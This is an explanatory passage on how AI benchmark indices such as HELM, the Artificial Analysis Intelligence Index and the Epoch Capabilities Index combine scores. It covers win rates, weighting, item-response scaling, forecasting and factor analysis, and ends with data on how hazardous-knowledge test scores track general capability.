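| Robustness | Worst-case accuracy after small changes to the text, such as typos |
| Fairness | Worst-case accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect |
| Bias | Whether the model's text favours or stereotypes some groups |
| Toxicity | How often the model writes abusive text |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing the model needs |

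HELM measures 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric in its grid. It also has 26 more scenarios for closer study of particular skills and risks, including reasoning, copying copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

HELM gave every model the same simple prompts, with five solved examples before each question. This made the scores comparable, although Liang and colleagues warn that a model that does poorly under their conditions may do well under others. The average model had results on 96.0% of the core scenarios, up from less than a fifth before HELM.

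HELM revealed some weaknesses that accuracy scores alone would have missed. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text contained small changes. Across all scenarios, though, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated.

### Mean win rate

To turn many columns into one ranking, the early HELM leaderboards used the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over benchmarks. With *n* benchmarks and *m* models,

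mean win rate of A = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n, where wⱼ = (models that A beats on benchmark j) / (m − 1).

Counting wins lets HELM combine scenarios that use different metrics. One scenario might count exact answers while another measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, and averaging those scores would be like averaging kilograms and metres. A win records only which of two models scored higher on a scenario, so wins can be averaged across scenarios.

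The drawback is that a model's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins, depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose A beats B on the first two of three tests and loses the third, so A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Two weaker models, C and D, then join the table. They lose to both A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A's win rate stays at 0.67 while B's rises to 0.78, so B now leads even though neither model's test scores have changed.

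| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Benchmark 2 | 75% | 72% | 55% | 40% |
| Benchmark 3 | 60% | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| Mean win rate, A and B only | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
| Mean win rate, all four models | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Mean score | 71.7% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 50.3% |

B now leads by 0.78 to 0.67, although neither model's scores have changed. C and D score below B on every benchmark. They also score below A on the first two, but they beat A on the third. A's five-point loss to B on that benchmark used to count as one lost comparison. A now loses three comparisons there, while its ten-point win over B on the first benchmark still counts as one win over B. The mean score puts A ahead with or without C and D.

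This also happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU to rank models by their average position on accuracy, speed and output length, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. In high-school world history, they started with 15 models and added Llama 2, which was fairly fast but less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind two models it had been beating. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. More accurate models are often slower, so reversals should be rarer in an index made only of accuracy scores.

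Replacing the mean win rate with another ranking rule does not fully solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tests as voters. For a rule that uses only each test's ranking, the conditions are that no single test decides everything, that model A ranks above model B if every test ranks it higher, and that the order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two. Mean win rate meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

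A majority vote between each pair of models meets the third condition, but it can produce a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model wins one vote and loses one, so no ranking is consistent with all three results.

Gordienko and colleagues point out that Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every conceivable pattern of rankings, whereas real tests produce only some of them. In one helpful pattern, the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Majority voting among the metrics then gives a consistent ranking, and adding new models doesn't change the order of the existing ones. The pattern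 held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, which is fewer than half. A tester can check for it before relying on a majority ranking.

### From HELM Lite to HELM Capabilities

The full grid was expensive to run, and in December 2023 its developers released a smaller version, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues), that ranks models on accuracy alone. They left out robustness and fairness because simple measures of both had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because probabilities were no longer available for many newer commercial models. They added tests of medicine, law and translation.

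HELM Lite still ranked models by mean win rate. GPT-4 came first overall, but GPT-4 Turbo scored best on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower overall because it was worse at following instructions, and HELM Lite is strict about the format of answers. A hospital that picked the overall winner would have passed over the model with the best medical score, partly because of formatting, which matters little when a doctor reads the answer.

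*HELM Capabilities*, by Xu, Mai and Liang, changed the method in March 2025. They chose one benchmark for each of five abilities, looking for recent, well-made tests that the best models had not yet saturated. They then ranked 22 models by their mean score on the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ability | Items used | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,000 | 20% |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 448 | 20% |
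| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 20% |
| WildBench | Dialogue | 1,000 | 20% |
| Omni-MATH | Mathematics | 1,000 | 20% |

Four of these already produce a score between 0 and 1. On WildBench, three judge models mark each reply from 1 to 10, so the team converts the mark with

rescaled score = (mark − 1) / 9.

A mark of 7 becomes 0.67.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the mean win rate: it depends on which models are compared, as the example with C and D shows, and small differences in score can change it a lot. If A had scored 62.5% on the third benchmark instead of 60%, a difference that can easily be due to chance, it would have overtaken C and D there. Its mean win rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.89, putting it back ahead of B, while its mean score would have risen by less than one point.

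HELM's software entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Software in maintenance mode usually gets repairs but few new features. Leading models now score near the maximum on GPQA's hardest questions, so the fifth of the HELM Capabilities score that comes from GPQA does little to show which of them is better.

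### The weights inside an equal average

An equal average looks neutral, but three things besides the stated weights determine how much each benchmark counts.

When benchmarks overlap, an equal average gives extra weight to what they share. HELM Lite includes two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of the same set of search questions. If each counts as one of ten equal columns, mathematics gets 20% of the weight and the search questions get another 20%, compared with 10% for medicine. Computer security gets only 2%, because it is one of the five MMLU subjects that share a column. Robustness and fairness both followed accuracy closely, so an equal average of the three would have come close to counting accuracy three times, and dropping them reduced the overlap.

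A test's influence on the index also depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose an index gives equal weight to a virology test, on which the leading models score between 58% and 62%, and a mathematics test, on which they score between 30% and 80%. The virology test can add at most 2 points to the difference between two models' index scores, while the mathematics test can add up to 25, so the index ranks these models almost entirely by mathematics. Once a test is saturated, it adds almost the same amount to every leading model's total and barely affects their order.

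HELM Capabilities shows how one test can decide which model ranks first. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, against 0.674 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to a high score on Omni-MATH. Claude had the best scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and other models led on IFEval and WildBench. Each of the five tests counts for a fifth of the mean, so Gemini's lead of 0.005 would disappear if it had scored 0.025 lower on Omni-MATH alone.

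Guessing also makes the scales unequal. A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions and close to zero on Omni-MATH's open-ended ones. Rising from there to a perfect score therefore adds 15 points to the HELM Capabilities average through GPQA and 20 through Omni-MATH. Correcting for guessing would remove this difference, but not the difference in how hard each point is to gain. As Zhang and Hardt note, progress on a test where gains come easily raises an average more than progress on a harder one.

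A tester could also divide each test's scores by their spread, so that every test separates the models equally. But the spread, like the mean win rate, depends on which models are in the table. Dividing by it would also magnify the four-point range on the virology test, much of which may be due to chance.

An average gives zero weight to any benchmark it leaves out. None of the five tests in HELM Capabilities is about virology or cybersecurity. A developer could greatly improve a model's skill at troubleshooting virology experiments without changing its HELM score, unless the model's general science or reasoning improved too.

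### Diversity and stability

Weights matter little if all the tests rank the models in the same order, but a great deal when the tests disagree, which is also when combining them adds the most information. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off on 18 benchmark collections, including three from HELM.

Their measure of diversity is 0 if every test ranks the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are as varied as random ones. Their measure of sensitivity is how far a ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For collections that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of other models whose inclusion would most change the order. In more than half of these collections, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

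For collections that average scores, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in each test's key with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as lowering the test's weight. The experiment therefore shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking based on six varied tests, had a diversity of 0.82. Even when no test could lose more than half its weight, one of its top 100 models could move by about 45 places. Models in that group may have had such similar scores that small changes were enough to move them a long way.

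More diverse collections were more sensitive, meaning that a larger share of model pairs changed order. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for collections that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. No real collection had a better trade-off between the two than a straight line between two artificial extremes, one test copied 100 times and 100 tests with random scores. These are worst cases, because a computer searched for the most damaging change. An ordinary new model would usually disturb a ranking much less. The result rests on only 18 collections, and the researchers had to fill in missing scores for some of those that use win rates.

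As long as biology scores rise in step with scores in other fields, an index that mixes them will be fairly stable, and its virology component will add little information beyond the other tests. The component becomes informative when a model's biology scores are higher or lower than its other scores would predict. The model's place in the index then depends heavily on how much weight the index's makers gave to biology.

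### An index with explicit weights

Some testers publish unequal weights for the tests in their indices. The current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1 from November 2026, groups nine tests into four categories that each count for 25% of the score, so the individual tests can't all have the same weight.

| Category | Component | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: long office projects | 15% |
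| | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset: physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: accuracy of factual answers | 10% |
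| | AA-Omniscience: avoiding made-up answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond: 1,000 difficult exam questions | 10% |

Agentic tasks carry 60% of this index's weight, so static benchmarks are now the smaller part. AA-Omniscience appears twice because a model can answer many factual questions correctly and still invent answers to those it can't. An index based on accuracy alone would not penalise invented answers.

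AA-Briefcase brings back the problem of relative scores. Judges compare two models' work on the same project, and the results produce an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, which normally shifts as new opponents arrive. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index and converts it with

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth 5 points on this component and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Freezing the ratings means that a newcomer cannot reverse the order of two older models, as C and D did to A and B. The cost is that a model keeps a rating based on the opponents available when it joined.

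Published weights are still a judgement. The general category had 18% of the weight in June 2026, 30% in September and 25% from October, although its contents also changed. In early September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, Claude Fable 5.1 led the index and GPT-6 Astra was second. Later that month Artificial Analysis replaced two tests with a combined weight of 15%, and the two models tied at 53 points. GPT-6 Astra did better on both replacements. Its 7.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone was worth 0.7 points on the index.

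Version 5, in October, had a larger effect. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version raised the share of weight on tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60% and gave more weight to demanding agentic tasks. The gap may have widened because developers had tuned open models to the public questions, or because those models are weaker at long tasks. Since both changes came at once, the index doesn't show which explanation is right.

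Scores from different versions of the index are also not comparable. Fable 5.1's score went from 66 on an earlier version to 53 in late September. To track progress over years, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index. It borrows from the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the data to set how much each benchmark counts.

### Medicine as a separate index

Artificial Analysis also tests models on HealthBench but reports the results separately, so health conversations have no weight in its main index. The index also has no dedicated test of virology. Anyone interested in a sensitive domain therefore needs an index built for it. Stanford researchers used HELM's software to build one for medicine, MedHELM, which has its own leaderboard and covers a broader range of medical tasks than the single licensing exam in HELM Lite.

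Even an index limited to one subject depends on how its tests are weighted. A hypothetical medical index might have eight tests of writing clinical notes and two of spotting dangerous drug combinations. Model X scores 90% on every writing test and 60% on both drug tests, while Model Y scores 80% on everything. X leads by 84 to 80 if each test counts equally, but Y leads by 80 to 75 if the two groups of tests count equally. The first method favours the group with the most tests, which may have more only because they were easier to write. The second depends on how the index's designers grouped the tests. A hospital that wants help with prescriptions should probably look at the drug tests and ignore both totals.

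### One number or the whole table

The simplest answer to these difficulties is to publish every score, as HELM does, and let readers decide what matters. Liang and colleagues warned readers of HELM Lite not to read too much into its ranking. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. According to IT之家, Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Opus 5.5. These results favor Kimi for command-line work and Opus for difficult science questions, but a reader who saw only the overall scores would choose Opus for both.

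Defenders of averages usually reply that people need a summary. The original HELM produced nearly 3,000 numbers, from 98 combinations of scenario and metric on 30 models, and few buyers or officials will read them all. Without a published average, they would make their own summary, perhaps from the two or three tests they had heard of, and so weight the tests more crudely. Artificial Analysis defends its index as a helpful synthesis but concedes that it may not apply directly to every use.

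Publishing the table with the summary takes little extra work and lets a reader check how much the summary depends on its weights. If one model beats another on every test, it stays ahead under any set of positive weights. Otherwise, it helps to calculate how far the weights would have to move to change the ranking. In the example with A and B, A is 10 points ahead on the first benchmark, 3 ahead on the second and 5 behind on the third. With the first two weighted equally, A keeps the higher mean score until the third benchmark carries about 57% of the total weight. That makes A a fairly safe choice for a general-purpose purchase. But if the third benchmark is the virology test and the question is which model knows more virology, that test should carry all of the weight, which puts B ahead.

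## How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

However it is weighted, an average can only compare models that took the same tests, and models released years apart rarely did. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems. GPT-5 scores 87% on the competition problems, so testing it on the school problems would reveal little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations, even after excluding models with three scores or fewer.

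The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper that the index's method is based on, and two of the paper's five authors work there. But Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

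### The formula

The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. Item response theory uses the same formula for single questions, but Epoch AI applies it to a benchmark's average score because results for each question are often unavailable. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that relies on the index, Epoch AI first corrects the scores for guessing.

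The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
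| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 86.9% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The first three rows are Epoch AI's, and the last two follow from the formula. The best models of late 2026 have ECI scores between 169 and 174. Across that range, the expected benchmark score rises by about 4 points on WeirdML and by less than half a point on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, no longer separates the leading models. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI provides about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model at 145, but only about a third as much about a model at 170.

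The ECI therefore has no fixed benchmark weights. A benchmark has the most influence on the scores of models whose capability is close to its difficulty, so a saturated benchmark loses its influence on the leading models' scores even if it stays in the index.

### How shared results link benchmarks

Two benchmarks can be compared if some models have taken both. Say that each has a slope of 0.1 and that one model scores 80% on the easier benchmark and 20% on the harder. Rearranging the formula gives

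C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α,

which is +13.9 for the easier benchmark and −13.9 for the harder one. The harder benchmark is therefore 27.7 points more difficult. Now add an old model that scored 50% on the easier benchmark and a new model that scored 50% on the harder one. They have no test in common, but the formula puts the new model 27.7 points ahead.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock competition problems. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on the competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of still harder mathematics questions. These and other results from models that took more than one of the tests link all three on one scale.

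When only one model links two tests, an error in its score can distort the comparison. If the linking model in the invented example had memorised some of the easier test and scored 90% on it, the estimated gap would grow from 27.7 points to 35.8, and the new model's lead over the old one would grow with it. Using more shared models reduces the effect of such errors. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to track the price of AI services, requires benchmarks that link older and newer models to have at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and to still separate the newer models. Only ten benchmarks met these requirements.

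Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values whose predicted scores best match the real ones. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

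### The Bayesian version

The original method used the single set of values that best fit the scores. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method on November 4, 2026, according to its *Alexander Barry* page. The new method generates thousands of complete sets of values, each plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The two anchor models have no intervals because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

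Complete sets also help when comparing two models. If a hard benchmark is slightly easier than its estimate, the scores of all the models that did well on it are probably a little too high. Subtracting one model's score from another's partly cancels this shared error. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even though one model is ahead in nearly every set.

To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* still gives an older rule that requires only four benchmarks. The stricter rule makes sense because a model that scores 99% on four easy benchmarks could be anywhere above them on the scale. The calculation does not use release dates or training costs, so a model does not get a higher ECI just for being newer or more expensive.

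### The trend and the current standings

Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026 include these models, each of which had the highest score when it came out.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | 121–130 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | anchor |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 | 141–144 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | anchor |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 153–157 |
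| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 159–166 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, it rose by about 6 points a year.

In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. At the recent rate, five points is about four months of progress. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2, which the blogger Zvi also reports in *AI #195*.

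Fable 5.2's score of 174 isn't directly comparable with the September forecast, because the forecast used the old method and the score used the new one. The forecast for mid-November, based on the September trend, was 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November because of the new method or new test results. If Fable 5.2 gained the same three points, it would have scored about 171 on the September scale, which is above the trend but well inside the interval.

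### Forecasts and comparisons with other measures

Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast on past data. They fitted a straight line to the best scores up to September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. The line slightly underestimated the best scores of the following year, when reasoning models spread. This is fairly encouraging for forecasts a year ahead, but a straight line cannot predict a change in how developers build models.

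To make its capability estimates easier to interpret, the paper compares them with the time horizons published by METR, an independent testing organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but with data from only about ten models. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to predict time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does.

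Long forecasts are much less precise. Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, and translated the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

They also combined the scores with data on training. Their central estimate was that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the full range was from no reduction to fiftyfold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's separate index for cybersecurity put the best open model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

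### Detecting an acceleration

A sudden speed-up in AI progress would give governments and developers less time to prepare. It is hard to see in single benchmarks, since several may saturate in quick succession only because they were about equally difficult. To test whether their scale could reveal a speed-up, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise in the data, the method detected the change within two to three months.

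The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. At the 38% rate, if one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further. On real data, the estimated speed-up in spring 2024 was a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

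Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. Progress on the first three had accelerated, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted it best. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, perhaps because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, although there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

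The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. This includes much laboratory work, so a faster-rising ECI is weak evidence that models' skill in virology is rising faster too.

### Selective scores and mixed settings

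Developers choose which of their own results to publish. If a company runs ten benchmarks and reports only its five best scores, the formula cannot account for the missing five, and the model's ECI will probably be too high. Epoch AI replies that it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad. This is a reasonable answer for recent models, but it is less convincing for the older benchmarks Epoch AI added to extend the scale, because those scores came from developers' reports.

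Independent testing does not correct for a developer training a model specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI concedes that the index overestimates the capability of such a model.

Epoch AI runs its own tests consistently, but the outside results also often use different prompts, tools and reasoning budgets. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, which listed reasoning settings separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, and its score on the mock competition problems rose from 36% to 78%. The 4.4-point ECI difference equals nearly four months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-5's ECI differed by less than half a point between its medium and high settings.

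Testers also scored Claude Fable 5's blocked questions in different ways, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains. The Bayesian method's noise estimate can allow for random differences between test settings, but it cannot correct a difference that consistently helps or hurts one company's models.

### Few hard benchmarks at the top

ECI scores are least certain for the newest models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to separate them. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of Epoch AI's data, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would put an AI model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The post warns against relying on the exact figures, but the margin widens at high scores because the formula's curve flattens as scores approach 100%.

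New benchmarks have the opposite problem, because nearly all models do badly on them at first and most scores fall on the flat bottom part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are until more models do well on them.

Later results can therefore change a model's ECI even if nobody tests that model again. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch AI's scores as 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. In the September data they were 161.6 and 162.5. Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight and says they occur because it estimates all the values together. These shifts are small compared with the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, but they roughly halved the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anyone comparing two leading models should take both scores from the same release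 of the index.

### What a point means

The choice of benchmarks affects the result, as it does with an equal average. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. *Frontier Lag* lists five groups of benchmarks in the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. No group is specifically about biology or medicine.

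*Messier* (2026), a collection of results from agentic tests, offers some outside support for the ECI's ranking. It used a simpler formula on individual tasks and ranked 74 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This comparison covers only the order of the models, so it does not show whether the distances between their ECI scores are right.

Those distances depend on the formula. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the gap between it and a perfect score) by a fixed amount on each benchmark, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. No evidence from outside the tests shows that equal gains are equally useful or equally dangerous. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but make progress look faster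 or slower, so claims about acceleration depend more on the choice of formula than rankings do.

The zero point and unit size are arbitrary too. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer science benchmark, adapts Epoch AI's method but sets the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and uses a different unit. According to a profile of Epoch AI, scores from Anthropic's internal version, which is built mostly on private benchmarks, also can't be compared directly with the public ones.

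METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using human working time as its unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the ECI as a trade-off, because doing without an outside unit lets it combine many more benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret. Epoch AI accepts that a single ECI value means nothing by itself and recommends comparing models instead. It says a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a sevenfold annual increase in the time horizon. No similar conversion exists between ECI points and how much a model could help someone in a virology laboratory.

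## What a single number hides

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no group of biology benchmarks, so anyone who uses it to judge a model's skill in virology assumes that general capability predicts that skill. Researchers can test part of this assumption by checking whether models that score well on general tests also score well on tests of hazardous knowledge. But a task may need several skills, and a model with a high average can still lack one of them.

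### Factor analysis in plain terms

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains why. Factor analysis is a method for finding such hidden quantities, called factors. Given a table of scores with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, it is used to find a small number of factors that can reproduce the correlations between the columns.

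With one factor, the formula for each score, measured in standard deviations from the test's average, is

score = loading × factor + remainder.

A test's loading is how strongly the test reflects the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains, and the product of two tests' loadings is the correlation that one factor predicts between them. If a virology test has a loading of 0.9 and a mathematics test 0.8, the factor explains 81% of the variation in virology scores and 64% in mathematics scores, and the two tests should correlate at 0.72. When the real correlations differ a lot from these predictions, the analyst needs a second factor.

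A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between test-takers. To decide how many are real, researchers often repeat the analysis on random numbers and keep only the factors or components that are larger than chance would produce.

Neither method explains why the scores rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as an ability that causes it. Language models might share a general ability, but their scores could also rise and fall together because the models train on much of the same text and later models tend to be better at everything.

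### The evidence for one general factor

Benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of using a computer and completing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

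The post offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a model could hardly become much better in general without also becoming better at virology. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds produce similar correlations, but a general index is a less reliable guide to virology ability in the contingent world, because a developer could put extra work into virology, or none, and the index might barely change.

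Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same pattern across most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be closing.

The size of the general factor depends heavily on which models are in the data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from July 2026, treating each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. Among the 96 test-takers with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date alone explained about half of the differences on this factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every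 benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance.

A general index could separate old models from new ones very well and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models knows more virology. Suppose a model's virology score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to virology, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all models from the past three years, the general part has a standard deviation of 15 points, so it accounts for 225/250, or 90%, of the variance in virology scores. Among this month's leading models, which are about equally capable, the general part has a standard deviation of only 3 points, so it accounts for 9/34, or 26%, of the variance.

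### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests allow this, they gave each model a capability score using the first principal component of results on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU and MedQA. This component captured about 71% of the variation in results across 26 chat models. They then measured the rank correlation between the capability scores and results on each safety test.

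One of these tests was WMDP, the set of questions on knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. The published correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues inverted the scores, so that a model with less hazardous knowledge counts as safer. The correlations are strongly positive when more correct answers mean a higher score, as is usual.

| Test | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
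|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| GPQA, for comparison | 0.777 | 0.772 |

Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge tracked general capability at least as closely as scores on GPQA, an ordinary science exam, did. In these data, more capable models nearly always scored higher on the hazardous-knowledge tests.

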